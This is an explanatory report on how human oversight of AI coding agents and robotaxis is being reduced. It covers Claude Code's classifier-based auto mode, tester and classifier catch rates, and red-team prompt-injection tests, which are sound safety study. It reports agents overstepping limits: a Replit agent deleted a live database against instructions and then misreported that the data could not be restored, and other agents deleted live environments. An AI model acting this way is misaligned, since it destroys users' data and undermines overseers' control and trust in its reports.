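He also argues that banks, hospitals, drug companies and airlines could already be far more productive with less oversight, but they keep it because the people who approve decisions face serious consequences for a bad one and aren't fired for holding too many meetings. Catalini and his co-authors partly agree. They expect firms to keep paying for expert reviewers in health care, finance and defence if regulation or liability penalizes failure. This is a good reason to doubt that competition will remove oversight from every high-stakes domain, but it applies only to decisions where a bad outcome would bring a real penalty. A hospital may face ruin over a fatal overdose but almost no penalty for a delayed appointment that lets a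 disease progress.

Lee predicts that competitive pressure will not force such organisations to "abandon human review altogether". That would still be true of a firm that kept a reviewer who approves nearly everything in seconds. His argument is strongest when a hospital is choosing new software, because a few people can spend weeks on one proposal. It is weaker for the thousands of small decisions the software then makes about individual patients, who may never learn that an agent was involved.

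## How coding agents moved from human approval to automatic checks

Many other users, like Timothy B. Lee, gave Claude Code blanket permission for common commands. Anthropic, the AI company that sells Claude Code, originally had the agent ask before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction that the computer carries out directly). So many users stopped reading these requests, or switched them off, that in 2026 the company began using a second AI model to approve them. Anthropic also measured how well people review such requests.

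### How users escaped the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a product announcement from March 2026, describes the old default as safe but says it didn't let users start a large task and walk away. Users who wanted longer runs could put the agent in a sandbox, but they had to reconfigure it for each new capability, and it no longer isolated the agent once a task needed network access. It was easier to turn off all approval requests with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

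Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the same month, reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By then 62 per cent of users had used the bypass setting or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, a share that was growing by about a percentage point a week.

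Most commands are harmless, which explains part of the high approval rate. But when the agent shows users a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Some of the gap must arise because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command to list some files. Even so, the gap suggests that approving single commands had become a formality, while people still exercised judgement over plans.

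### A second model takes over the approvals

In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions against the user's request before they run. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and the agent then tries a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes asking for approval.

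Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview and recommended it for isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, unless the user had already chosen another mode. Large organisations and cloud customers still had to opt in. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for recent versions of Claude Code in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so new users get automatic approval without choosing it.

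After this change, a program monitors agents' actions as they work, instead of a person approving those actions beforehand. The agents are still supervised as long as somebody checks the finished code in time. At Adobe, agents in auto mode build and verify pricing pages for more than 90 countries, and engineers review the result. At the robotics company Nuro, research agents run overnight, and people review their code changes in the morning.

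The automatic check also uses only a small amount of extra computing for each action, and in August Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for it. A deployer therefore has little commercial reason to turn it off, which is unusual for a form of supervision. But the classifier may share the agent's blind spots, since in March it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models the agent itself could run on.

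### Testing people against the classifier

Before changing the default, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

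The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 planted commands (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

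If either the person or the classifier could have stopped a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent. That is little more than half a percentage point above the classifier alone.

If people were equally likely to notice any dangerous command, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed (13.6 per cent), rather than six. The commands that the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a human reviewer and an AI model may not be independent checks, even though they are different kinds of checker.

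Testers rejected about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start. Approval fatigue also cannot fully explain why testers approved dangerous commands, because about five in six of those who saw one early still approved it.

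These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier inequality, which showed when review is worth its cost. If the agent again errs in 1 per cent of decisions and each uncaught error costs $1,000, the testers' reviews would prevent an average loss of $1.36 per decision and the classifier would prevent $8.90. Adding a human reviewer to the classifier would prevent about six cents more, which pays for less than four seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. If an error cost $1 million, the same improvement would be worth $57 per decision, enough to justify a careful review.

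### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product that did best in the study, and it presents auto mode as a way to leave its newest models running for hours. The testers had no project of their own at risk. An engineer protecting her company's customer records would presumably read more carefully than someone paid to complete an exercise, although people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care too. The study is therefore better evidence about habitual clicking than about the best a careful reviewer can do.

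In an earlier test, Anthropic used 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 per cent of them, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. It wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions, which shows that people do catch errors in their own work. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action.

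The company also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

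Outside firms tested the system against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, supplied synthetic attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no extra checks, so that result mostly reflects the models' own resistance.

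Without the classifier, most users would realistically have approved actions carelessly or skipped approval altogether, and there is good evidence that auto mode is better than either. The evidence that it is better than review by an expert who has time to read is much weaker. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a service runs on.

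### When agents changed live systems

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval, but it deleted the live database during a freeze on changes. The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

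The freeze evidently did not lock the database, so the requirement for human approval worked only if the agent obeyed it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and starting work on a planning-only mode. The separation limits the damage an agent can do even if the user isn't watching.

Amazon disputes the most prominent case, which involves a December 2025 outage at its cloud business, AWS. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, to make changes. According to Reuters, the newspaper reported that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours. According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the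 outages small but foreseeable.

Amazon confirms the interruption but blames user error, saying that somebody misconfigured an access role and that this could have caused the same problem with any developer tool. It also says that the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, that no customer contacted it about the problem, and that a second outage described by the newspaper never happened. Both explanations of the December outage can be true, because an agent can do serious damage only if somebody has given it too much access, and a person with the same access might have paused before deleting a working environment. Amazon afterwards required peer review for production access.

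Amazon and the press also disagree about whether the company restored more human approval after its shopping site failed several times in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites an internal note that promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements. It says that AI-written code caused none of the incidents and that only one involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki.

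Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, had a smaller accident when he let Claude Code carry out changes to a website from start to finish. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the agent to erase the live site and years of course data (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for removing the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

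Grigorev, Replit and Amazon each faced the consequences of their own accidents and concluded that agents need more safeguards. This fits the earlier prediction that firms check more when they bear the loss. It gives less reason to expect safeguards on agents whose mistakes harm strangers.

### More code, and longer runs

Among business customers that have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25 per cent more pull requests, according to Anthropic. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main program. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, since the keenest programmers may have adopted it first. If a team submits 25 per cent more changes and its reviewers work the same hours, each change gets a fifth less review time on average.

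An unnamed Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had come to rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Nolan also reports that stories of huge productivity gains at AI labs have encouraged companies to push engineers to produce more code with AI, often without proper oversight. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code review, told her that firms can easily measure the extra output but struggle to trace its later effects. His company profits from that worry, but the difficulty is real, because a manager sees the additional pull requests this month and may not see a resulting fault until next year.

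The pressure came from users at least as much as from rivals. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off permission checks entirely. The mode's classifier now blocks at least one action in about a tenth of Gusto's sessions. OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode, so neither developer could easily return to asking users to approve every command.

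Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) had already shown that users tended to drop manual approval as they gained experience. It drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. The longest 0.1 per cent of runs nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

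The long runs grew steadily, without jumping whenever a new model came out. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The researchers infer a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than users give them. In support, they cite an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

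That comparison is weak evidence that people are too cautious. METR's estimate is for a 50 per cent success rate in a setting where failure has no consequences, and few companies would leave an agent alone with a customer database at that success rate. As the researchers point out, the five hours are also the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs. Still, the gap is evidence against the strongest version of the argument from competitive pressure, which is that competition forces firms to use all the autonomy available.

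The study gives a more optimistic picture than the tester experiment of what experienced users do once they stop approving each step. They interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, and the researchers interpret this as a sign of active monitoring. They may be right, but the most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping an agent because it has hung shows that a user is following its progress, but not that they are watching for danger.

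About 73 per cent of actions by agents that other companies built appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. An AI model made these judgements and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share of actions involving a person is probably lower than 73 per cent. People were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Software engineering made up nearly half of the activity. Loosening supervision is less risky there than in most fields because programmers can run code and see whether it works. The researchers note that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

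### Why reviewers lose their grip

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh argued in 2025 against building fully autonomous agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. People handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and save slow, deliberate thought for unusual ones. Prompts that almost always deserve a yes train users to approve by habit, and the prompt for a dangerous command looks like all the others. Users also have a conflict of interest, because they must decide whether to stop the agent while wanting the task finished.

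Operators can lose skill as well as attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency that needs human skill. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who use agents, and they describe a feedback loop that older machines did not have. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success when they train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident summaries over agents that make problems easy to find.

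The evidence for these claims varies. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent among Anthropic's testers happened within single sessions, so it supports the claim about attention but cannot show a loss of skill. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on evidence from other kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts and early experiments, such as one with essay writers. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis that they do not test.

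Attentive, skilled people can still fail if they can't see what the agent did. Samir Passi, the third author, makes this case with Ranjit Singh in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer for the research institute Data & Society. They say a supervisor needs to know what the agent can and cannot do, see its actions, control its behaviour, and have the chance to intervene in time. Makers of agents tend to concentrate on the chance to intervene, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

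Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory that was testing agents on its routine work. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the results for each fly and then for the group. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the scientists at first counted it as a success. They found the error only when they reviewed the steps.

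Retracing agents' steps is slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east, a question a person could answer with a list and a map. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

### What better design could do

If people are poor at judging commands one at a time, designers can give them fewer, more meaningful decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a coherent piece of work and then showing the user all the changes together. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with larger questions. People are also still useful for judging finished code. Nolan cites a METR study in which human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a prominent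 automated test.

People who review only plans could miss actions that depart from them, since experienced programmers sometimes assume that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes. A sensible split would have the classifier watch individual actions while people judge plans and results. Both could check the few actions capable of destroying a live system.

Designers can also make faults easier to see. In the fruit-fly laboratory, a researcher checked another analysis by graphing the movement of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so two lines that rise and fall together quickly show an error. Passi and Singh prefer cues like this to a scrolling log of everything the agent does. But if the agent mislabels every video frame by one, the lines still alternate and the graph looks right.

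Employers who plant errors to test their reviewers, as Anthropic did, can learn a lot from just two. A reviewer who normally catches 90 per cent of errors will miss both 1 per cent of the time, while one who catches 13.6 per cent will miss both about 75 per cent of the time. Mitchell and colleagues propose that missed errors should trigger a break, a change of task or more training. Breaks alone would not have been enough for Anthropic's testers, who caught only about 17 per cent of errors when they were fresh.

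Mitchell and colleagues also want companies to separate the reviewer from whoever benefits when the agent's work is approved, to drop output targets that discourage careful reading, and to have staff regularly do the work without AI. These measures address causes that a better screen cannot, but neither Mitchell and colleagues nor Passi and Singh test whether the measures work for agents. Planted errors and timed reviews are also a form of workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder.

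Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its tester study is the best support for that view. Passi and Singh agree that nobody can usefully review everything, but they want companies to add friction deliberately at the points where a person can still change the outcome. They observe that market incentives often reward agents that finish tasks smoothly over agents whose work is easy to inspect.

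## Removing the safety driver from robotaxis

A programmer can review an agent's work the next morning, but a turn made by a self-driving car can't be undone by the time anyone reviews it. Developers therefore started with live monitoring by safety drivers, one employee in each car who sat behind the wheel, watched the road and took over when the software made a mistake. This makes little commercial sense in a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, because the company pays for both the software and a driver.

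### What it costs to keep a person in the car

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. In February 2026, its 3,000 vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides every week, according to *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo's post about its remote staff. That is about ten miles per ride, including the miles driven empty, which would take 40 minutes if the cars average 15 miles an hour. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, a safety driver would add nearly $17 to the cost of the average ride.

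Remote staff are much cheaper than safety drivers. Waymo had about 70 on duty around the world at any time, roughly one for every 43 vehicles. Their combined work time is less than two minutes per ride, which would cost about 73 cents at the same wage. The wage and the speed are guesses, but even if the cars went twice as fast, safety drivers would still cost more than ten times as much.

The figure of 43 vehicles per person on duty somewhat overstates how thinly Waymo spreads its staff, because the whole fleet is never moving at once. Assuming a speed of 15 miles an hour, an average of about 1,600 cars would be moving at any moment, or 23 for each person on duty.

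### What remote staff can and cannot do

When Waymo's software cannot interpret a scene, it sends a question to remote staff, and it can use or reject their answer. The staff do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and Waymo objects to comparing them with airline dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. A separate team in the United States works with emergency services and handles the aftermath of collisions.

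In this arrangement, an agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, so oversight depends on the software detecting that something is wrong. If a car fails to recognise a closed lane, it may never request help, and no employee is watching the road who might notice the cones. Between requests, a Waymo is unsupervised in the strict sense, since nobody checks its driving in time to prevent a crash. The company studies incidents afterwards and can correct the software in every car.

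Remote staff couldn't prevent most crashes even if they were watching. The typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour covers about 13 feet in 250 milliseconds, before anyone has read the question or thought about the answer. The delay matters much less when the car has stopped and is waiting for advice.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. All seven companies refused to disclose how often these staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, said only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility said such numbers were not comparable between companies and could mislead people.

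Waymo's staffing sets only a loose upper limit on the rate of requests. Seventy people working without a pause provide about 706,000 minutes a week, so if each request took a minute, they could answer one for every six miles the fleet drove. The true rate may be far lower, but outsiders can't tell. Even a published rate would be hard to interpret, because requests could fall as the software improves or as it becomes overconfident.

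Markey's office also found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. These workers make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Average connection delays across the industry ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. No federal standard sets a maximum delay. The report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but at most of these companies, remote staff only give advice. Tesla's can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

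Several companies said their vehicles would pull over if the connection failed. Markey's office replied that this assumes the car can find a safe place to stop without help, which is a fair objection on a freeway with no shoulder.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents.

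The software had stopped correctly, but human advice then led it to break the law. All seven companies had assured Markey that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, so his office reasonably cites the case against them. His office also asks whether the employee lacked a US licence or had a slow connection. Someone working in Michigan probably had a licence, and Waymo's domestic connections are faster than its overseas ones. The employee may have given a careless or confused answer, which better equipment would not necessarily prevent.

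This was one of many such incidents. By the time Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by its cars since the start of the school year (The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)). The fault, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, was that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

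Waymo updated the software in all 3,067 affected cars. No authority could correct a bad habit in human drivers that way. But most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had failed.

### The case for leaving the car alone

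Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles. People also drive badly, so an unsupervised machine may already be safer than a person. This is the most serious objection to compulsory supervision.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It estimates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82 per cent, and in 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. If robotaxi rides replace trips with human drivers, a supervision rule that slows their spread could leave more people hurt.

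Waymo produced this comparison itself, so the method matters. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo used police data on human drivers in the areas where its cars operate, adjusted the data for location and road type, and excluded freeways. It also added an estimate for unreported injury crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts that correction at 32 per cent. Some correction is fair, because Waymo has to report every contact, while human drivers often don't report theirs. Without the correction, the reduction would still be roughly three-quarters.

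Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are in the car to be hurt. The comparison also does not control for the time of day, and it compares new cars with expensive sensors to human-driven cars that include old models and distracted drivers. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) think it mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a sober professional driver in a recent car would want a comparison with that kind of driver, which would probably show a smaller difference.

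The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, reached a similar result in an independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered fewer miles, driven earlier.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| **Driverless miles** | 271 million | About 50 million |
| **Period** | 2019 to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
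| **Cities** | Five | Four |
| **Injury crashes compared with human drivers** | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| **Waymo's freeway driving** | Left out | None in the period |

The researchers read federal reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them to the police (ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*). By that standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If the researchers should have counted twice as many Waymo crashes, its rate would still have been 37 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

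The study includes only about 64 Waymo crashes, however, so its results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher.

Crash counts are a poor measure of safety without mileage. Waymo cars were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes that California recorded in 2026 up to 19 November (Land Line, *California to Waymo*, 2026), but Waymo has by far the most robotaxis there. In Los Angeles, its accidents tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

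The definition of a crash matters as much. Infobae reports 797 Waymo crashes in six months under a federal rule that covers any physical contact. At four million miles a week, that is about 7.7 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate in the IIHS study. If people would have reported only 22 per cent of these crashes to the police, the comparable rate is about 1.7 per million miles.

A robotaxi company's mileage is uncertain unless the company publishes it. Infobae puts Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, half of what the company reported in February. Waymo's running totals for March and June imply about 3.9 million a week, so a crash rate calculated from the lower figure would be about twice as high. IIHS could calculate a rate only because Waymo volunteers its mileage, and other companies do not have to disclose theirs.

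There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets. But neither study measures whether a Waymo would be safer with a safety driver than without one, which is the comparison that matters for a supervision rule. Some of the 185 injury crashes must have been somebody else's fault, and a safety driver might not have prevented them.

By a rough calculation, constant supervision on those streets would cost more than it is worth. Waymo had about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. At $25 an hour and 15 miles an hour, safety drivers would cost about $2.4 million over that distance. If they prevented half the crashes, that would be nearly $5 million per crash prevented. Only about three of the 185 injury crashes involved serious injury or death. Safety drivers would also find it difficult to stay alert, because a driver who covered 190 miles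 a day would see an injury crash about once every 21 years.

### What the average leaves out

Both comparisons omit freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in 2025. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence that a car travelling much faster will respond safely to a closed lane with people working in it.

The average also counts only crashes. A car that speeds through a construction zone or illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes, so it slightly improves the company's record. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that summary safety statistics can work as public relations that plays down such unusual cases. Road workers and schoolchildren may face a particular danger from robotaxis even where the average risk has fallen.

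NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that a shared fault can affect several cars at once. Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the zones or had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

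Waymo took its cars off freeways, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software to recognise construction zones better and slow down in them. It also enabled remote staff to do more to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

Frequent updates also make Waymo's safety record harder to interpret, because its average covers software from several years and a new version can introduce a fault that earlier miles could not reveal. Waymo's fleet is large enough to reveal common failures quickly. Its own benchmark implies that human drivers have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse than they are. The fleet would cover that distance in three and a half weeks. Deaths are too rare to be checked this quickly, and Clubic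 notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to analyse them separately.

An attentive person in the car would probably have noticed the cones. The case for a safety driver is therefore much stronger on freeways with construction work than on ordinary streets, and a rule could require a driver only where the software has a known weakness. Waymo did something similar after more freeway incidents in November. It stopped carrying passengers on freeways but continued to test there with specialists behind the wheel.

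### Tesla removes the controls too

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with employees, called safety monitors, riding in the cars. In 2026 it began carrying passengers there without monitors. Some of its Model Y robotaxis still had monitors in October, according to The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026). By November Tesla had registered about 1,307 robotaxis in Texas, and about 573 Cybercabs were on the road in Austin (International Business Times, *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab*, 2026).

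The Cybercab is a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers have an emergency button that stops the car and connects them to an operator (Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026)). Waymo can put a specialist back behind the wheel when its software proves unreliable, but Tesla can't do that in the Cybercab. Tesla has begun taking orders for the car from invited private buyers.

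There is much less evidence about the safety of Tesla's robotaxis. International Business Times reports that the Cybercab had no major incidents in more than two months. Even if each of the 573 Cybercabs had driven 100 miles a day for 60 days, they would have covered only about 3.4 million miles. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about a 48 per cent chance of driving that far without a serious crash. Tesla started with just over 40 Cybercabs, so the real distance was probably much shorter, which would make the clean record even weaker evidence of safety.

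Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complained that Tesla regularly redacts the details of its crash reports and that the agency does not require companies to submit mileage. The letter, which Senator Richard Blumenthal also signed, criticises Tesla's safety claims for Full Self-Driving, the driver-assistance system in its private cars. Tesla compared crashes in its cars that set off an airbag with a national count of crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which includes milder crashes. These claims concern cars with a human driver, so they are little evidence of whether robotaxis are safe.

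Tesla's service in the San Francisco Bay Area still has a safety supervisor in each car, although the company has removed supervision in another state. The states' rules probably explain this difference more than their roads do.

### Enforcement by permit

Under federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet safety standards and need no approval before putting them on the road. NHTSA can investigate afterwards. It opened an inquiry into the Cybercab's certification within a day of its September launch, but the cars kept running. States can stop driverless cars more directly. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required commercial operators of driverless vehicles to hold an authorisation, which the state can limit, suspend or revoke if they endanger the public. California has had a permit system for longer and has used it against two leading companies.

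In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

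California's action against Waymo was narrower. On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from operating or testing on any freeway in the state, and it announced the ban six days later.

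California's DMV called Waymo's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that nobody was hurt in the incidents, but that they continued after an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective measures. To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The ban has no set end date, and the DMV will decide whether to lift it after reviewing Waymo's corrections. Utah, by contrast, loosens doctors' review of AI prescriptions in fixed stages.

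Waymo went further than the order required by also suspending freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The pause puts Waymo at a competitive disadvantage, since losing freeways could change the routes, length and price of its rides compared with Uber or Lyft (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). This counts against the view that competition always forces companies to carry on, although Waymo had a regulator's finding against it and would have struggled to defend a crash elsewhere.

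On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls that covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision.

The other recall concerns police who direct traffic by hand. In May a Waymo stopped when an officer signalled, but passing traffic then blocked its view of him, and it rolled forward into another vehicle. Waymo had already finished the update for this problem when it filed the recall. At the end of November it was still working on the fix for closed lanes, and its cars were still off the freeways.

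A permit lets a regulator act before anyone is injured and without proving damages in court. California restricted Waymo five days after the second incident but did not restrict its city service, which has better evidence behind it. Waymo now has to convince the DMV before it can resume, whereas after the May incidents it decided for itself when to do so.

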